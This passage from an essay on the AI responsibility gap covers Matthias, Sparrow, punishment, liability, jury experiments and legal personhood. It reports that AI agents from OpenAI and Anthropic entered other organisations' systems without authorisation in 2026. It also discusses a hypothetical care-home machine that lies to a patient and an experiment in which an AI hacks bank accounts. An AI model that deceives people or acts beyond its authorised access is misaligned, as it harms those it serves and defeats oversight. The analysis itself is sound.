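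Matthias thinks programmers have gradually lost control of their programs. Someone who writes every line of a program can find and correct any mistake in it. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, contains no list of what it has learned, so its makers can only test it. If it keeps learning after they sell it, their tests go out of date. If it also acts somewhere they cannot see, they may not hear about a fault until it has caused harm. Matthias doubts that society will give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

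The care-home machine's manual presumably doesn't cover lying to patients, so the home can blame the manufacturer for the lie, as with the exploding candle. The manufacturer can answer that the machine had already left the factory when it learned which sentences calmed this patient. If both are telling the truth, neither is responsible on Matthias's argument.

A harm that nobody is to blame for does not always leave a responsibility gap. Matthias describes a technician who steers a Mars rover by radio and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Few people would feel that someone had escaped blame. It is much harder to accept the lie to the woman as a harm that nobody is responsible for.

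### Sparrow on programmers, commanders and machines

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion about weapons, and also asks whether the machine itself could be blamed. He imagines a robot aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not mistaken its target, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

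The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. Sparrow also thinks that the more the aircraft learns and chooses for itself, the less its programmers can be held responsible for its choices, just as parents are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that shells can land off target, and he answers for the deaths if they do. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unreliable. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the officer would go to prison for a decision he did not make.

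The remaining candidate is the aircraft itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment must make the wrongdoer suffer. The army could dock the aircraft's wages, lock it in a hangar, give it electric shocks or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment if the aircraft did not mind. Its suffering would also have to move us as a person's does. If we punished it and then learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. Sparrow points out that such an aircraft would be a full moral person, so there would be no point in sending it to war to save soldiers' lives, since its death would matter as much as theirs.

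Sparrow does not believe that machines will ever reach this point. For the foreseeable future, he expects the more advanced ones to be like child soldiers. Children make their own decisions, so the adults who send them to fight do not fully control them, but the children understand too little to deserve punishment. Sparrow holds that nobody may fight with a weapon if its nature typically leaves no one to answer for the people it kills, because the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that armies should not use such machines.

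The same reasoning would clear everyone in the care home case. The manufacturer is in the programmers' position, the home is in the officer's, and the machine presumably cannot be made to suffer. Sparrow's conclusion is about war, but the woman's family also seem entitled to know who was responsible and why, and Pope Leo asks for much the same in his encyclical. If no one could ever tell them, the home should not have let a machine decide what to tell patients about a death.

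Sparrow relies heavily on the claim that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. That seems too strong. A general who sends a unit with a record of massacres into a village shares the blame if it kills the villagers, even though every soldier chose to shoot. Military law can hold commanders liable for crimes by their troops that they should have known about and failed to prevent. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* describes the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that could fill the gap in responsibility for autonomous weapons. Sparrow could reply that the general is responsible for sending the unit, not for the shooting, and that an officer who sends a well-tested aircraft has done nothing comparable.

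*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument because it rests on an incoherent assumption. One version of this objection is that if the aircraft really decides, it is to blame, and if it doesn't, it is carrying out decisions that people made. The example of child soldiers is a reasonable reply, because a ten-year-old with a rifle really does decide to fire, and most of us still would not put him on trial.

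### Can anyone punish a machine?

Zac Cogley calls Sparrow's worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and replies to it in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. A defender of the functional view can also question whether blame depends on punishment. Suppose a man poisons his wife and then has a stroke that leaves him unable to suffer. Punishing him would be pointless, but he is still to blame for the murder. Sparrow could answer that the man was able to suffer when he poisoned her, whereas the care-home machine never was.

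Schmitz and Bryson have a different reason for thinking that people cannot punish machines. Engineers can easily build a system that avoids penalties, but they can just as easily remove the aversion or delete the memories connected with it. Nobody can do this to an official who fears prison. Schmitz and Bryson compare deleting a harmful program to swatting a fly, which does not hold the fly responsible. On this view, even a machine that dreaded deletion would be a poor subject for punishment, because its owner could switch off the dread before the sentence. The law could forbid this, but it would then depend on the owner's fear of punishment.

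### Answering for a risk

The most common reply to Matthias is that people can be to blame for harm they could not predict in detail. A man who drives home drunk does not know whether he will hit anyone. If he hits someone, we blame him, because he knew the risk and took it. Developers who know that their chatbots sometimes say false things to please people are in a similar position when they sell one to a care home.

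Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate point. He also dismisses statistical knowledge, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts perform well does not guarantee that a particular lift will. But the drunk driver is guilty even though he too has only statistical knowledge.

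This reply is most useful to the tool view, since it keeps the blame with people. But the blame has to match the risk. Suppose the manufacturer tried the machine with 500 patients for a year, had their conversations checked and found no lie. The risk it knowingly took was small, so it deserves little blame, even though the woman nearly died. Anyone who thinks such a serious harm calls for serious blame will say the reply has narrowed the gap but not closed it.

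In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could close this gap by agreeing in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous machine does. The director of the care home could do this before the machine spoke to its first patient. The family would then know whom to hold responsible, and the director would have a strong reason to test the machine thoroughly.

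It is less clear that signing would make the director guilty. If a mother offers to go to prison for her son, the court will refuse, because her offer does not make the crime hers. There is a stronger case for holding the director guilty, since she signs beforehand and could refuse to install the machine. But that makes her responsible for her own decision to install it, which is the same kind of responsibility the drunk driver has.

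### Paying without being to blame

Courts can also make someone pay without finding anyone guilty. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways American law could do this for AI. An employer usually has to pay for the harm an employee does at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong, and judges could treat a company's AI system like an employee. They could also treat it as a defective product under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Justice Roger Traynor of California gave the classic reason for strict liability in 1944, which is that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers.

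Any position can use this reply, but it especially helps defenders of the neutral-category view, who can excuse everyone and still want someone to pay the woman's hospital bills. The family might want more than money, though, because if it comes from an insurer that had never heard of the home, nobody has admitted to wronging her.

### Harms that are nobody's fault

If everyone took proper care, perhaps the family should think of the lie as they would of a sandstorm. On the tool view, it was then an accident, and there is no responsibility gap because nobody lied and nobody deserves blame. We look for a liar because the machine produced a false sentence for a purpose on fourteen evenings, as a liar would.

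This reply is less useful to the other positions. Some defenders of the neutral category think the machine did something wrong, which a sandstorm cannot do. On the functional view, a machine that met List's and Semler's conditions would itself be to blame, so there would be no gap. People who fear free beings without souls will see the gap as another reason not to build them.

"Nobody's fault" is also the reply companies could most easily abuse. A court or an inquiry should accept it only after finding out how the manufacturer tested the machine, what complaints the manufacturer had received and who at the home was reading the records.

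### Whom do people blame?

Philosophers debate whether blaming a machine makes sense, but psychologists have found that many people do it. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 people in the United States a story about a farm where "Jarvis" uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions. The story also varied in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether a dry season made many people ill or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. Each participant read one of the 12 versions and rated the act and the agent from 1 to 7.

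Whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot made no significant overall difference to how wrong people thought the act was. Whether Jarvis knew mattered most. The published version of *Guilty Artificial Minds* adds that people were unwilling to say that the robot "knew" only in a manner of speaking, though they could have. It also reports the surprising finding that people blamed robots less when someone was harmed than when nobody was. Its explanation is that people sense the danger of letting a responsible human escape blame. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, suspected that people blame AI systems because they think such systems can have guilty states of mind.

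These attitudes may not hold when people meet a real robot. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, found that people were more willing to punish an unemotional robot than to blame it, but more so online than in person. In their laboratory study, people were unwilling to do either.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on how people divide blame, each with between 50 and about 160 British and American participants. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money and the system decides to hack bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 50 people who read it gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the user 45. In another version, the user ordered the hacking, and the AI's score fell to 47 while the user's rose to 87.

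Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack. Participants gave the person 94 and the AI only 25, so they blamed a human more than a machine for making the same choice. When the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the losses. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

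*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people held a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the newest of these experiments, with 199 American mock jurors. Each juror read two of four stories in which generative AI had contributed to an unintended harm, such as deleting a company's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed a check in both stories, 69, or 36 per cent, gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Jurors who thought of the AI systems in their daily lives as having minds were hardly more likely to do so.

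The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had given identical answers about a leaked manuscript, but they did very different things with the AI's share:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
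| Another juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Another juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

One juror gave all of the AI's share to the company, and another spread it in proportion to the original shares. The last moved it to the victim and the user and also reduced the company's share. Altogether, jurors had blamed the AI in 97 answers, and in 71 of those (73 per cent) they moved some of its share to the victim or the user. In 27 per cent of the 97 answers, they gave them more than a proportional share.

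This could cost the woman a lot of money. She was both the user and the victim, and she later refused her medicine, so a juror might already think her partly at fault. If her losses come to $100,000, raising her share of the fault from 10 to 25 per cent costs her $15,000 under the usual American rule. In a state that still applies contributory negligence, she gets nothing if she is even 1 per cent at fault. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care should be liable for everything the victim is owed, so that she can collect it from whichever of them has money.

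None of these results shows who is to blame. Stuart and Kneer told their participants that the robot could make its own decisions and, in half the versions, that it knew about the pollution, but philosophers dispute whether a robot can decide or know anything. People's answers also depend on who else is in the story, although adding a developer does not change what the user did. And a popular judgement can be wrong, as it was when courts in medieval France hanged pigs for killing children.

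Stuart and Kneer accept that such findings do not settle whether machines can deserve blame. They add that blaming machines would gain moral and legal significance if it became widespread, because public opinion often decides who is blameworthy. But public opinion can only decide who gets blamed, and people can be blamed without deserving it. The experiments are more useful as a warning that a jury may treat a victim unfairly when it cannot blame the machine.

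### Should the law treat a machine as a person?

A legal person is anything, such as a company, that can own property, owe money and appear in court in its own name. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots a similar status in the long run, as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund in the same resolution. Like the writers on Islamic law who suggest a limited legal personality for machines, it was looking for a way to pay victims.

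In 2018 more than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics signed an open letter against giving robots legal personhood. They thought the idea rested on an overestimate of what robots could do and feared that it would let manufacturers escape liability. A robot owns nothing unless someone gives it money, so a manufacturer could have put a small sum in the robot's account and left victims to claim against that. The European Commission never proposed the new status, and in October 2020 the European Parliament itself said that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. Instead, the European Union extended strict product liability to software, for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

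Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and inanimate objects, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah denied personhood to a list of things including AI, bodies of water, plants, the weather and astronomical objects. In Ohio, a bill introduced in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying or owning property.

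These laws are useful for determining whom a victim can sue, but they don't determine what a machine is. A legislature that declares AI non-sentient has not discovered anything about AI, just as declaring that companies are not persons would not change how any company behaved. Someone who holds the functional view can support all of these laws, because a moral agent could still have no money to pay damages.

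American courts already look to the people behind the machine. Carro and Lagnado describe the families of two teenagers who died by suicide after becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. The families blame the chatbots but sued the companies that made them. A 2026 Colorado law covers certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions. It requires courts to divide the fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed, and assigns no share to the machine.

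### The agents that broke in

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. No one had told them to, and these incidents are the most prominent examples so far of harm that no human chose. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

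The fullest public account of who was responsible came from Australia. In June an OpenAI agent obtained unpublished statistics from the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI said the agent had not reached any personal health records. The company discovered the access in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, had declined to appear.

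Kwon did not try to blame the agent. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he also said the breach "should not have happened". But he called it accidental, and his most specific admissions were about the delay in telling the government. He explained that people at OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts and had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical staff. On Matthias's conditions, they were responsible for the delay, because they knew of the breach and could have told the government at once.

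The break-in itself is a harder case. It happened while OpenAI was evaluating the model, so the company had chosen to run it and had set the test conditions. Whether OpenAI took a blameworthy risk depends on what it knew in June about how its agents behaved, and an apology in October cannot establish that. Kwon's statement resembles Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, since a senior person accepted responsibility for what a machine had done. But he did so afterwards, when refusing would have been very damaging.

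OpenAI and Anthropic also acknowledged at the hearing that the rules had left them free to decide whether to report such breaches, and both said they would accept a legal duty to report them, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Kwon said that "representatives of society need to make more decisions" so that companies were not making all of them. The Australian government was considering a reporting duty and reviewing whether the breach had broken the law. OpenAI had meanwhile begun to monitor its models in real time during training, and reported a later breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

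A duty to report would make somebody responsible for what happened after the first mistake, even if it remained unclear who was to blame for the mistake itself. Suppose a nurse at the care home had read the machine's records after the third evening and told the manager, who waited for legal advice while the machine told eleven more lies. The manager would have to answer for those eleven, regardless of who was responsible for the first three.
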